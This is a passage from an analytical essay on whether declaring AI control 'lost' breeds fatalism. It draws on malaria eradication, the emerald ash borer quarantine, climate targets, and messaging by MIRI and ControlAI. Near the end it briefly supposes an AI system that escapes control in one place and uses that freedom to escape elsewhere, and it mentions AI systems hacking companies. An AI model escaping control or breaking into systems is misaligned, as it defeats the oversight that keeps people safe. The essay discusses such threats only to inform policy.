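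Researchers could then run a panel study, putting these questions to the same people several times. If someone becomes fatalistic in March and stops supporting a pause in June, fatalism may have reduced their support. If the order is reversed, fatalism looks more like an excuse for having already stopped supporting a pause. Because a panel compares people with their own earlier answers, lifelong distrust can't account for the change. A political scandal between interviews still could, if it made people both more fatalistic and less willing to support new laws. The most fatalistic people might also stop answering, which could bias the results.

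For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, and 1,320 in June and July, the same core questions about AI. Pollsters could build on a survey like this by adding the questions about fatalism and following the same people through at least three rounds.

Experiments would give clearer answers. To test whether fatalism reduces support for restraint, researchers could tell a randomly chosen group that it is too late to control AI, then compare that group's support with everyone else's. To test whether people use fatalism as an excuse, they could ask everyone to help a campaign for AI regulation, randomly assigning each person a task that takes either a minute or an hour. If the people asked for an hour were more likely to say that regulation was hopeless, they would probably be justifying their refusal.

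A third experiment could tell a randomly chosen group about inspectors who had caught a company breaking safety rules. If this made people both less fatalistic and more supportive of a pause, there would be two possible explanations. Distrust might cause both fatalism and low support, or hearing about the inspectors might have raised support by making people less fatalistic. The first experiment would help decide between them. If telling people it was too late had made them more fatalistic without reducing their support, distrust would be the more likely cause.

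## Historical cases: when a goal was declared out of reach

Public bodies have sometimes given up a goal with a great deal of money, and even many lives, at stake. In 1969 the World Health Assembly, made up of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), accepted that it could not eradicate malaria everywhere in the near future. In January 2021 the US Department of Agriculture ended its quarantine against the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees.

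Much of the funding had disappeared, and many of the malaria resurgences had begun, before the Assembly voted in 1969. The surge of the 1970s was therefore not simply a result of declaring the goal out of reach.

### A promise of quick victory

WHO launched its malaria eradication programme in 1955. The insecticide DDT kept killing mosquitoes for six months or more after workers sprayed it on the walls of a house. WHO planned to spray every house in malarious areas for four or five years, until transmission stopped, and then spend about three years finding the last cases.

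Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, describe how the eradication plan crowded out other approaches to malaria. Programmes stopped draining marshes, and at first even malaria drugs were considered unnecessary. International money went only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and methods. A regional director of UNICEF dismissed the older aim of merely controlling malaria as "a primitive technique".

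The programme achieved a great deal. According to *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* (Baird, 2019), 1.8 billion people lived with malaria in 1955, and by 1969 transmission had ended in places that were home to 700 million. But the programme had almost no impact in most of sub-Saharan Africa.

The United States, which had provided more than 85% of the money in WHO's special malaria account, stopped paying in 1963. Litsios (2008), in *The third ten years of the World Health Organization*, dates the sharp fall in the account to 1965. WHO then had to use its regular budget, and member states began to examine the programme more closely. In 1967 they asked for a review of the whole strategy.

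The resolution that the Assembly adopted on 24 July 1969 kept malaria eradication as the ultimate goal and encouraged control "in the regions where eradication does not yet seem feasible". Baird calls the resolution a "white flag of strategic defeat", but it gave up only on quick eradication in some places.

### Money and cases after 1969

UNICEF and other major agencies then moved their support from malaria to general health programmes. Nájera and colleagues attribute this to the recognition that eradication would not be quick. The economic crisis of the early 1970s reduced budgets further, and oil shortages made insecticides more expensive.

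Foreign aid for malaria control totaled about $364 million between 1975 and 1994, according to *The Global Health System*, or roughly $18 million a year worldwide. Colombia alone spent an average of $3.2 million a year on its campaign between 1957 and 1969, when a dollar bought considerably more.

In the Indian subcontinent, reported malaria cases rose from nearly 2 million in 1972 to 6.5 million in 1976. In Uganda, *The past, present and future use of epidemiological intelligence* reports that WHO's decision disrupted malaria control. Political and economic turmoil then prevented any reasonable control until the late 1980s, so it is hard to tell how much damage the decision did.

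*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) identifies 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, based on a search of the medical literature. It records every cause suggested for each resurgence, so the categories of cause overlap.

| Suggested cause | Resurgences (out of 75) |
|---|---|
| Weakened control programme, for any reason | 68 |
| Programme short of money | 37 |
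| Complacency or poor execution | 32 |
| War or disaster disrupted the programme | 17 |
| Deliberate halt to the programme | 17 |
| Conditions more favourable to malaria, such as migration or new dams | 44 |
| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 |

These figures show the causes people suggested, which may not be the actual causes. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with detailed analysis, though 27 of those 45 also involved weakened programmes. The review counted a resurgence only where control measures had previously reduced malaria, so a lapse in those measures is an obvious explanation. The lead author's employer also received funding to help countries maintain malaria control, so it had some interest in the conclusion that such programmes need steady money. Still, 68 out of 75 is a large majority, and malaria often returned soon after spraying stopped.

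### How much did the declaration do?

The weakening of a malaria programme doesn't show that a declaration caused it. By the start dates that Cohen and colleagues list, 19 of the 75 resurgences began before 1969, including two of the most dramatic. India had reduced malaria to about 100,000 cases by 1965. When American supplies of DDT ended, it fell more than 30% short of the insecticide it needed, and by 1976 it had 6 million cases. Sri Lanka had only 17 cases in 1963 and mistakenly believed it had nearly won. It stopped spraying the next year, as WHO's plan recommended once transmission seemed to have ended, and had 538,000 cases in 1969.

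Resurgences did become more frequent after the resolution. On the same list, 14 began from 1960 to 1968 (about 1.6 a year) and 24 from 1969 to 1979 (about 2.2 a year). But by the later period more countries had suppressed malaria, so more could suffer a resurgence.

Colombia's malaria eradication campaign ran into trouble before 1969. *Costs and impact of the Malaria Eradication Campaign in Colombia, 1957-1969* (Padilla-Rodríguez and Olivera, 2025) reports that annual spending fell from $3.4 million in 1962 to $1.4 million in 1965, and the country suspended its main spraying campaign. By 1969 spending had recovered to $4.1 million, but spraying a house cost more than twice as much as in 1959, and workers sprayed fewer than half as many houses. Reported cases rose from about 4,000 in 1959 to 18,000 in 1965 and 39,000 in 1969.

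Donors sometimes withdrew because a programme was succeeding. Thailand lost its foreign aid for malaria control in 1970, after the share of blood tests that found malaria had fallen to 1.7%. Six years later the share was 8%. Withdrawing because a programme seemed to have failed could be just as harmful. In the 1980s the American aid agency USAID ended a project in Zanzibar, with about $1 million unspent, because people thought it had failed. On Zanzibar's island of Pemba, the malaria rate rose from 23% in 1989 to more than 60% in 1994. This is the review's clearest example of pessimism costing a programme its funding, and it was unrelated to the 1969 resolution.

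Insecticide resistance probably mattered less than money, but their effects are hard to separate. DDT was among the cheapest insecticides, so a country whose mosquitoes became resistant had to pay more for a substitute. Nicaragua's programme failed in 1960 when resistance coincided with a shortage of funds. In India, resistance was widespread, but DDT still partly worked and other insecticides were effective. Indonesia faced resistance to both insecticides and drugs, yet greatly reduced malaria once it stepped up its efforts.

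Baird puts more weight on the original promise of quick victory. India had an estimated 75 million malaria cases in 1947 and fewer than 350,000 in 1969, but people who had expected zero saw this as a defeat. The promise also damaged research. Because malaria seemed about to disappear, support for studying it shrank and training new specialists seemed less necessary. If WHO had told donors in 1955 that the work would take fifty years, the 1969 resolution would hardly have surprised them, and UNICEF would have had less reason to leave.

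WHO staff later thought the resolution had admitted too little. In a paper for a committee set up in 1975, they wrote that the 1969 strategy was sound but WHO had been unable to carry it out, because nobody involved was psychologically prepared to admit even partial failure. They concluded that "it was probably a mistake" to keep global eradication as the objective when it could not be achieved for decades. Some national programmes kept concentrating their work in the best-protected areas, in the name of preserving past achievements, while malaria spread elsewhere.

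Baird, by contrast, criticises WHO for surrendering without a "Plan B". Both criticisms can be right. WHO admitted that its plan had failed but had not prepared another, and many of its staff and partners carried on as if the plan hadn't failed. The declaration probably did some harm by giving UNICEF and others a reason to leave, but it can't have been the main cause of a decline in funding that began six years earlier. Donors can also leave without anyone declaring a goal hopeless. In February 2025 the US government ended 86% of USAID's programmes, according to *African leaders and regional institutions*, although WHO still officially aimed to eradicate malaria.

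### Ending the emerald ash borer quarantine

Officials first found the emerald ash borer, a beetle from East Asia, in the United States in 2002, in Michigan. The next year the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, put 13 Michigan counties under quarantine. Before shipping firewood or ash products from a quarantined area to another state, businesses had to treat them, for example by heating them or removing the bark. By 2018 the quarantine covered more than 1,100 counties, over a quarter of the contiguous United States, and no area had ever eradicated the beetle and left the quarantine.

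APHIS's *Removal of Emerald Ash Borer Domestic Quarantine Regulations* (2020) explains why the agency gave up on the quarantine. A mated female can fly up to 12.5 miles a day and live for six weeks, so some beetles may travel more than 100 miles. Traps work poorly, and an infestation usually goes undetected for at least three to five years. The law also allowed APHIS to regulate only commercial shipments between states, so it couldn't stop a family from taking infested logs on a camping trip. APHIS wanted to spend the money on biological control instead, mainly by breeding and releasing four species of tiny wasps that attack the beetle.

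The wasps are a way to adapt to the beetle rather than keep it out. They reproduce inside the beetle, so they are useless where it hasn't spread. APHIS said they had shown promise in protecting young ash trees that grow back after an infestation, but did not claim they would stop the beetle from spreading.

### What the critics said

APHIS received 146 comments on its proposal, and only 25 supported it as written. Several people thought the agency no longer considered the beetle a serious pest. Many others said the proposal undercut their efforts to warn the public about moving firewood. APHIS replied that it had made no such judgment about the beetle, but acknowledged that the proposal could have made some local campaigns harder. It funded a national firewood campaign so that the warnings would continue. Even when a decision to give up one method is carefully explained, people may take it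 to mean that the problem doesn't matter.

People in western states had the strongest case for keeping the quarantine. The Rocky Mountains and the largely treeless Great Plains separated them from the beetle, so it was most likely to arrive in a shipment of wood. APHIS agreed that ending the quarantine might bring the beetle west sooner but said the effect was hard to quantify. The agency knew of no studies of the damage the beetle might do there.

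One commenter objected that APHIS couldn't know how much the quarantine had achieved. APHIS answered that the growth from 13 counties to more than 1,100 showed that the programme had failed to prevent the beetle's spread. That is true, but it doesn't show how far the beetle would have spread without a quarantine, and a delay can be valuable even if the beetle eventually arrives. Suppose a city must spend $10 million to remove and replace its ash trees. At the 7% annual discount rate that APHIS used for other costs, delaying that expense for five years is worth about $2.9 million today. APHIS estimated that ending the quarantine would save businesses $18.8 million a year. It listed the costs an infestation can impose but couldn't say how many places would face them sooner if the quarantine ended.

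APHIS had better evidence that the quarantine was becoming less useful. Since 2012 it had allowed wood to move freely within any continuous quarantined area, so the rules mattered mainly at the edges. Funding was also shrinking while the area grew. So there was good evidence that the quarantine could not stop the beetle, but much weaker evidence that slowing it down wasn't worth the money.

Tribal Nations had other reasons to object. Several told APHIS that ash trees were important to their economy, culture or religion. USET, a tribal organisation, called the timing "less than ideal" for many nations in the Northeast that were still fighting the beetle. APHIS had already held a workshop to help nine tribes look for infestations and choose which trees to save, and promised more.

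States reacted differently when the federal government stopped regulating the emerald ash borer. Kansas followed suit and lifted its own quarantines in ten counties, according to the Kansas Department of Agriculture's *Kansas Management Plan for Emerald Ash Borer Will Change in 2021* (2021). Connecticut kept its restrictions on moving firewood, according to Connecticut DEEP's *Emerald Ash Borer No Longer Regulated by the USDA* (2021), published the day before the federal rule ended.

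It is still hard to say whether the change was a success. In June 2022 the beetle turned up in Oregon, its first known appearance on the West Coast. Critics had predicted such a spread, but if the infestation was at least three years old, as APHIS would expect, the beetle arrived while the quarantine was still in force. Beetles that travelled west in 2021 might not have been found until 2024 or later. APHIS had also ended its federal trapping survey in 2019, leaving most new discoveries to the public, so a change in the number of discoveries might not mean the beetle is spreading faster or slower.

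### Replacement goals and budgets

When an authority abandons a goal, a replacement gives people something to work towards, and both authorities offered one. In 1970 a WHO committee defined malaria control as achieving the greatest possible reduction in illness and death "with the available resources". A goal like that can't protect a budget, because if a donor halves its contribution, the programme can do half as much and still claim to be doing everything possible. WHO could have set a maximum number of cases for each region, which would have made the effect of a cut obvious.

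APHIS's replacement goal was almost as vague. APHIS (2020) said it still aimed "to maintain ash in the North American landscape", without saying how many trees or where. But the agency already had a method in use and had been preparing for the change for years. In its 2013 budget, it told Congress that biological control was the most promising long-term approach, and from 2015 it discussed ending the quarantine with state officials and forestry groups. WHO was slower to work out what should replace eradication. According to *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa*, the first serious attempt to address malaria control in that region after the campaign was a 1972 conference, three years after the resolution.

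Neither replacement goal came with a guaranteed budget. Commenters asked APHIS to reserve a fixed amount or share of its funding for biological control, but the agency refused because it wanted to be able to switch if something else worked better. It said it intended to spend a substantial portion on the wasps and had already committed money for releases in the coming years. Being able to switch is sensible while the agency is still learning what works, but it leaves supporters of the new approach with no guarantee that the funding will last beyond those commitments.

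The evidence behind the 1969 decision was strong for Africa, where spraying had barely worked. WHO estimated that its African Region still had 233 million malaria cases in 2022, so the Assembly was surely right that eradication was not close there. That judgment is harder to defend for Asia, where several countries had come very near to eliminating malaria. The Assembly distinguished between regions, but donors could easily take its decision as a single verdict on the whole programme.

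### Could either decision be undone?

Both authorities could change their minds, but they couldn't necessarily undo the consequences. When malaria resurged in Madagascar, the country brought it back under control by returning to DDT. Interest in worldwide eradication revived in the late 2000s, and *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* notes that WHO never officially abandoned the goal. But the revival took almost forty years, and by then many experienced specialists had left the field and enormous numbers of people had died.

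APHIS could reimpose a quarantine much faster, by issuing a new rule. But if ending the quarantine had let the beetle colonise a western forest ten years early, APHIS could not remove it. An authority considering whether to give up should therefore ask what it could recover if it turned out to be wrong, as well as whether it could legally reverse the decision.

These two cases show that an authority can abandon a goal without everyone giving up, and that donors often leave for reasons unrelated to any declaration. They also suggest that an authority should work out a replacement before announcing the change. They can't show how often declarations do harm, because two cases chosen for being well documented are not a fair sample. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if the Assembly had said nothing in 1969.

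These cases differ from AI in three ways. WHO and APHIS ran the programmes they were changing, while most people who might declare control of AI lost have no budget to redirect. Partial success was also still worth having in both cases, because each infection prevented or tree saved was a benefit, and this may not hold for AI. The comparison is weakest on what may be the greatest danger, which is that AI developers who hear that restraint has failed may decide to race, whereas the announcements could not change how mosquitoes or beetles behaved.

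## Historical cases: when admitting failure came late

Governments can also hold on to a goal for too long, and this may have happened twice in climate policy. For about two decades, many people who wanted to cut greenhouse gas emissions were reluctant to discuss how to adapt to a warmer climate. Later, United Nations officials kept saying that the world could stay below 1.5°C of warming, even as experts were saying it couldn't.

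### The taboo on adaptation

In climate policy, adaptation means measures such as sea walls, drought-resistant crops and storm warnings. Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) write in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* that adaptation seemed an important option when governments first discussed climate change in the 1980s. It then became an awkward subject for people campaigning to cut emissions, who worried that it would detract from their cause. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called it a "kind of laziness".

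Pielke and colleagues wanted more adaptation, so they had a reason to exaggerate the opposition to it, but Gore later confirmed part of their account. *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) quotes him telling The Economist that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. The journalist Olive Heffernan, quoted in Discover, remembered adaptation as "something of a dirty word", because it implied that countries could keep polluting and deal with the consequences later.

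Pielke and colleagues had good arguments against the taboo. Emission cuts take decades to affect the climate, so some warming was coming whatever governments did. People were also becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions. In the Philippines, the sea was rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was sinking the land by several centimetres a year or more. The sinking areas would have needed flood defences even if the world had stopped emitting carbon dioxide.

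Treating adaptation as a consequence of failed prevention also affected who got help. Pielke and colleagues complain that the UN climate convention would pay for measures with global environmental benefits, but not for those with only local ones. That rule worked against projects like sea walls, which mostly benefit the people who live behind them.

### The shortage of money

Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt to climate change, according to the latest UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates, cited in Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). In 2024, developed countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public money, about a tenth of that amount. This was only $1 billion more than the year before (allAfrica, 2026). At that rate, the funding would take about 275 years to reach $305 billion. Even if rich countries keep their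 promise to triple it by 2035, it will cover at most 29% of the need.

The old taboo on adaptation can't explain the whole funding gap. Gore dropped his objection in 2008 and UNEP now openly campaigns for adaptation, yet most of the money is still missing. Rich countries may be unwilling to pay for flood defences abroad. The taboo probably caused some delay in the 1990s, but nobody knows how much adaptation governments would have paid for without it.

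### "Keep 1.5°C alive"

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had campaigned hard for the lower figure. Many scientists applauded the agreement, but Hoppmann and Unger (2025), in an article for the Research Institute for Sustainability, note that many also thought the 1.5°C target was unlikely to be met.

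UN climate conferences adopted the slogan "Keep 1.5°C alive!" At the 2024 conference in Baku, delegates rarely mentioned that they were about to miss the target, although that year was on course to be the first above 1.5°C. One such year doesn't break the Paris Agreement, because the target refers to an average over decades. But Borenstein (2026) writes in *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’* that UN officials long insisted the target was within reach, although experts said it wasn't.

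It is harder to establish how many scientists privately agreed with those experts and kept quiet, but scientists did have reasons to be careful. *Communicating on 1.5°C*, a guide for climate scientists by Bird, Brandmayr and colleagues, drew on focus groups held in 2024. One lesson from the scientists' groups was to avoid accidentally encouraging "doomism". When the team tested messages on members of the public and on policy and media professionals, many felt strongly that discussing overshoot could encourage inaction. Overshoot means exceeding 1.5°C for a time and then cooling the planet back down. An article in Resilience complains that most scientists left it to the UN's climate science panel to announce that 1.5°C had gone.

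The UN's public position changed in October 2025, when Secretary-General António Guterres said of the 1.5°C target that "overshooting is now inevitable," according to eNCA's *Overshooting 1.5C climate target 'inevitable'*. Six days later, The Irish Times' *World faces ‘devastating consequences’ after missing 1.5 degrees climate target* (2025) quoted him as saying, "Let's recognise our failure." According to Eos, UNEP first called staying below 1.5°C impossible, rather than unlikely, in a report on overshoot published in September 2026.

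UNEP then replaced the target it uses to measure progress. In the best remaining scenario in its *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow that scenario, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their latest pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

The UN still doesn't describe the change consistently. UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, has a headline calling the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable". Inger Andersen, who runs UNEP, told Borenstein that 1.5°C was still the goal but that the world now had to approach it from above.

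### Was it right to hold on to the target?

Defenders of the 1.5°C target argue that it is useful even if the world misses it. Hoppmann and Unger compare it to an ambitious opening demand in a salary negotiation, which can raise the final salary even if the employer rejects it. Citizens can also use the target to hold governments to account. Further emissions cuts still matter after warming passes 1.5°C. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who worked on UNEP's overshoot report, told Borenstein that every five years of delay adds at least a tenth of a degree to peak warming. When the report came out, Al-Monitor (2026) quoted a reaction that overshoot was no reason to "give up and surrender 1.5C".

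Critics reply that refusing to admit failure delayed planning for overshoot. UNEP's own figures provide some evidence for this. As late as 2025, UNEP measured national pledges against a scenario in which countries had started making deep cuts in 2020, which they hadn't. It did not assess the new overshoot scenarios until 2026. A city that designed its drains for 1.5°C of warming may now have to replace them.

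But admitting failure earlier may not have improved preparation much. Developing countries lack the money to adapt even to the warming they already have, which UN officials never denied. If governments wouldn't pay for that adaptation, an earlier warning about overshoot might not have persuaded them to pay for more.

An official can also say that the world will pass 1.5°C and that further cuts are still worth making, which is roughly what UNEP says now. The main disadvantage is that an easier target can make the same performance look better. When UNEP changed its scenario, the shortfall in countries' pledges for 2035 shrank by more than a third, from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion.

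The way an organisation admits failure matters too. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, thought UNEP's overshoot report described the problem well but not the way out. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics objects that the report mentions phasing out fossil fuels only once, in passing. When WHO admitted in 1969 that quick malaria eradication had failed, it similarly had not yet worked out what to do next. It is too early to tell whether the UN's admission has made governments try harder or given them an excuse to try less.

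### Why organisations admit failure late

Besides fearing that people will stop trying, officials may worry about their organisation's reputation and budget. Hoppmann and Unger warn that missing the 1.5°C target damages credibility because it suggests that governments weren't committed to it. Admitting that a goal can't be met also becomes more embarrassing the longer an organisation has insisted that it can.

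Suppose the director of an agency knows that its programme will fail. If she says so now, donors will cut the agency's budget by 20%. If she waits, the failure will be obvious to everyone in five years and donors will cut the budget by 50%, but she plans to retire in three. Waiting spares her the cut but leaves the agency with a larger one. Donors could change this by promising to keep funding organisations that report failure early and have a sensible plan for what to do next.

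People may also carry on because of what they have already spent, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Imagine a city that has spent $80 million on a flood barrier. Its engineers discover that finishing the barrier will cost another $50 million and prevent only $30 million of damage. The city can't recover the $80 million either way, and finishing would lose it another $20 million, so it should stop. But the officials who approved the barrier would have to admit they had wasted the money, and they may prefer to finish it.

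But carrying on is the right choice when the remaining benefits outweigh the remaining costs. If the barrier would prevent $60 million of damage, the city should finish it, even though the whole project will have cost far more than it saves.

By this test, continuing to cut emissions after missing 1.5°C isn't escalation of commitment, because each cut still prevents some damage. Insisting that the target is achievable could be, because campaigners, cities and companies had built plans and slogans around the number and would have to revise them if they gave it up. But they may also have defended it because they thought it was a useful negotiating position or sincerely hoped to meet it. The public record doesn't show which motive was strongest.

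### Does planning for failure weaken prevention?

Researchers have tested the fear behind the adaptation taboo, which is that people who learn about adaptation might feel safer and lose interest in cutting emissions. Psychologists call this risk compensation, as when a driver speeds up after putting on a seat belt. Hearing about sea walls and droughts might instead make the danger feel more real and increase support for cuts, an effect known as risk salience.

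Most of the experiments count against risk compensation. *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate* (Evans, Milfont and Lawrence, 2014) found that people who had thought about adaptation in their own area were more willing to reduce their personal emissions. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015), participants read a news article about an irrigation technology. Political moderates who read that it would help farmers cope with drought gave climate change a higher priority than those who read that it would save energy or reduce emissions. A second experiment didn't reproduce this result, but neither experiment gave any sign that discussing adaptation reduced support for cutting emissions.

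Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, recruited 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a 90-second video about cover crops, which farmers plant to protect the soil. One version presented these crops as a way to reduce emissions, and the other as a way to protect farms from climate change. The researchers then asked the farmers whether they supported a national agreement to cut farming emissions, and later checked who had applied for a government subsidy for cover crops.

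| What the farmers watched | Supported the emissions agreement | Applied for the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 54% | 15.4% |
| Video about reducing emissions | 66% | 16.8% |
| Video about adaptation | 75% | 15.6% |

The adaptation video clearly didn't reduce support for cutting emissions. It may not have been better than the other video, since the difference between them could easily be due to chance. It mainly affected farmers who weren't strongly opposed to the agreement to begin with. Neither video changed what farmers did. About half of all the farmers said they intended to apply for the subsidy, but only 16% did.

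Byfuglien and colleagues also describe five experiments in four countries. In two of them, people's attitudes to cutting emissions improved when they focused on adaptation first. Surveys in *Hand in Hand* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2015) also showed that people who supported either adaptation or emissions cuts usually supported both, though this may only mean that people who worry about the climate favour doing more of everything.

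After an experiment with 2,182 people in Germany, researchers concluded that describing climate damage as close to home may lead people to favour adaptation over cutting emissions. Vivid local warnings could therefore shift support away from cutting emissions, even if information about adaptation does not.

Fallback plans meant to undo the damage may be riskier than those that only limit it, because people who hear "we will miss the target, but we can come back" might relax more than people who hear "we will miss the target, so build a sea wall". Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues report that hearing about technologies that could remove carbon dioxide from the air or cool the planet directly weakened support for cutting emissions in some studies, strengthened it in others, and had no effect in others. This matters for overshoot, because the world can return to 1.5°C only if it removes a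 great deal of carbon dioxide.

The fear of risk compensation persists partly because it sounds plausible. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, gave people in Britain an argument that climate-altering technologies would weaken other climate policies, or an argument that they wouldn't. Overall, people found the first argument more convincing, but this doesn't show whether risk compensation happens.

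These experiments also tested ordinary people and farmers, whereas the taboo was mostly about governments. A minister who already wants to avoid cutting emissions could use an adaptation plan as an excuse, even if voters react sensibly to it, and none of the experiments tested for this.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

As with the climate message trials, the main difference is that warming comes in degrees, while losing control of AI may be all or nothing. Before the point of no return, the closest equivalent to avoiding a tenth of a degree is lowering the chance of losing control by a percentage point.

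In one respect, admitting failure late also does fairly little harm in climate policy, because the emission cuts people made in pursuit of 1.5°C help limit overshoot too. People who survived a permanent loss of control of AI might get no similar benefit from prevention work they did after the point of no return.

If control can be lost by degrees, the climate comparison becomes more useful. A government might lose control of AI in one industry but keep it in hospitals and the power grid, and would then have good reason to protect what remained. It could copy UNEP's new approach and try to limit how far the loss goes and how long it lasts. For example, it could set a maximum time for disconnecting a dangerous system, or list the services that must be able to run without AI. People could admit that they had missed the original goal and still have something definite to work towards.

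Even then, a partial loss might grow. Carbon dioxide doesn't resist attempts to remove it, but an AI system that had escaped control in one place might use its freedom to escape elsewhere. The climate has self-reinforcing dangers too. Melting ice sheets and dying forests could make some damage permanent even if temperatures later fall, and Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to "irrecoverable overshoot"* (2026) warns of an overshoot the world can't come back from. So "every fraction counts" is a good rule only as long as small losses don't set off much larger ones.

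Scientists could watch average warming reach 1.4°C and predict roughly when it would pass 1.5°C, so UN officials eventually had to concede that it would. Nobody has a comparable measure of human control over AI, so officials who want to deny that control is slipping could do so for much longer, and people who declare it lost too early would be harder to prove wrong.

Fallback plans may encourage risk-taking among AI developers more than among the public. A company that makes money from a risky system might take more chances if it believes the government can shut the system down in an emergency. An emergency shutdown, like carbon removal, is meant to reverse the failure, while stored food and backup power, like a sea wall, limit the damage. The climate experiments give little reason to fear that stockpiling food would make the public careless about AI, but they are much weaker evidence of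 how a shutdown plan would affect AI companies.

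## How AI advocates and researchers have spoken about being too late

UN officials may have treated the 1.5°C climate target as achievable for too long. People who expect an AI catastrophe risk the opposite mistake, because describing the danger too convincingly may persuade listeners that nothing can be done. Between 2023 and December 2026, the best-known pessimists usually dealt with this by following each grim forecast with a demand, and they very rarely declared that control of AI was already lost.

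### MIRI turns to politics

In 2023, the year after Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity", MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum on AI. Senator Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon wrote in *Malo Bourgon Statement* that humanity was nowhere near knowing how to align AI and that "time seems to be running short". He still hoped that a large research effort, perhaps lasting generations, would succeed.

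In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. MIRI thought political efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked even less promising. This is the strongest form of the wager argument, because MIRI was choosing among unlikely plans without assuming that any of them would work.

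Some people thought MIRI's shift away from research was a mistake. One MIRI staff member wanted to keep a substantial focus on research. A reader predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics but would dissuade people from technical work. The worry is reasonable, since a student who hears a well-known research group say that research will come too late may choose another career. MIRI kept some research going, but nobody has measured how many people its message put off.

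MIRI (2024) said in May that its new objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide "before it is too late". Meanwhile, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules and controls on computing power needed to halt dangerous development if they later decided to. An off-switch would also delay the point of no return by giving people another way to reverse course.

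Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It replied that many staff at other organisations privately agreed with it but gave the public a weaker version, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. It also thought that only the full message would motivate drastic action. MIRI gave no evidence for this last claim and admitted that it was hard to measure which kinds of publicity worked. Later message tests suggest that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the general public. But MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers, and ControlAI's results with British parliamentarians suggest that such warnings can work on them.

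### Too late for what?

In August 2025 Nate Soares of MIRI told The Atlantic that time had run out for technical safeguards. After 2023, this was the closest MIRI came to declaring loss, but Soares was ruling out only one way of preventing catastrophe. Less than two months later, he was calling for a global ban on advanced AI research, according to a Politico article quoted in *Nate Soares*, an online encyclopedia entry. He argued that superintelligence would be impossible to control once it existed, which is a reason to stop anyone from building it.

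The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, makes its warning conditional. Two months later, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI proposed a draft agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI until development could go ahead without risks such as extinction.

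MIRI (2025) wrote in December that the race to superintelligence had put humanity "on course for disaster". It was also trying to raise $6 million, in its first fundraiser for six years, to help the world find a better course. An organisation that needs donations has a reason not to declare loss, because few people will donate to prevent something they have been told can't be prevented. This doesn't show that MIRI was insincere. Yudkowsky had called survival unattainable in 2022, even though saying so probably didn't help MIRI raise money.

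In 2026, MIRI continued to pair forecasts of catastrophe with calls for action. In May, MIRI (2026) called catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, then mentioned widespread calls for an international ban. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) described its work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks and "the need for a global halt". Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien marked the book's first anniversary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", and wrote that they needed "all hands on deck".

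MIRI's forecast had hardly changed since 2022, but the organization sounded much more hopeful, even though AI systems were now far more capable and had begun hacking into companies. After 2023 its hopes depended mainly on politics, so they could rise while the technical outlook got worse. In an update that autumn, MIRI wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun".

### "While we still can"

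Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, has used some language that sounds like a declaration that control is already lost. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, published in The Spectator, he wrote that AI was "accelerating beyond anyone's ability to control it". But he was describing a process that people could still stop, and his other articles in 2026 called on governments to stop it. In June, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* asked countries to agree on a ban. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, meaning an incident that reveals a greater danger.

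Warnings to act "while we still can" are conditional, and their weakness is that they set no date. A campaigner could repeat the phrase every year for twenty years, and nobody could prove it wrong until it was too late to matter.

A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggested that Britain prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. Under this plan, British officials could act before the rest of the world agrees.

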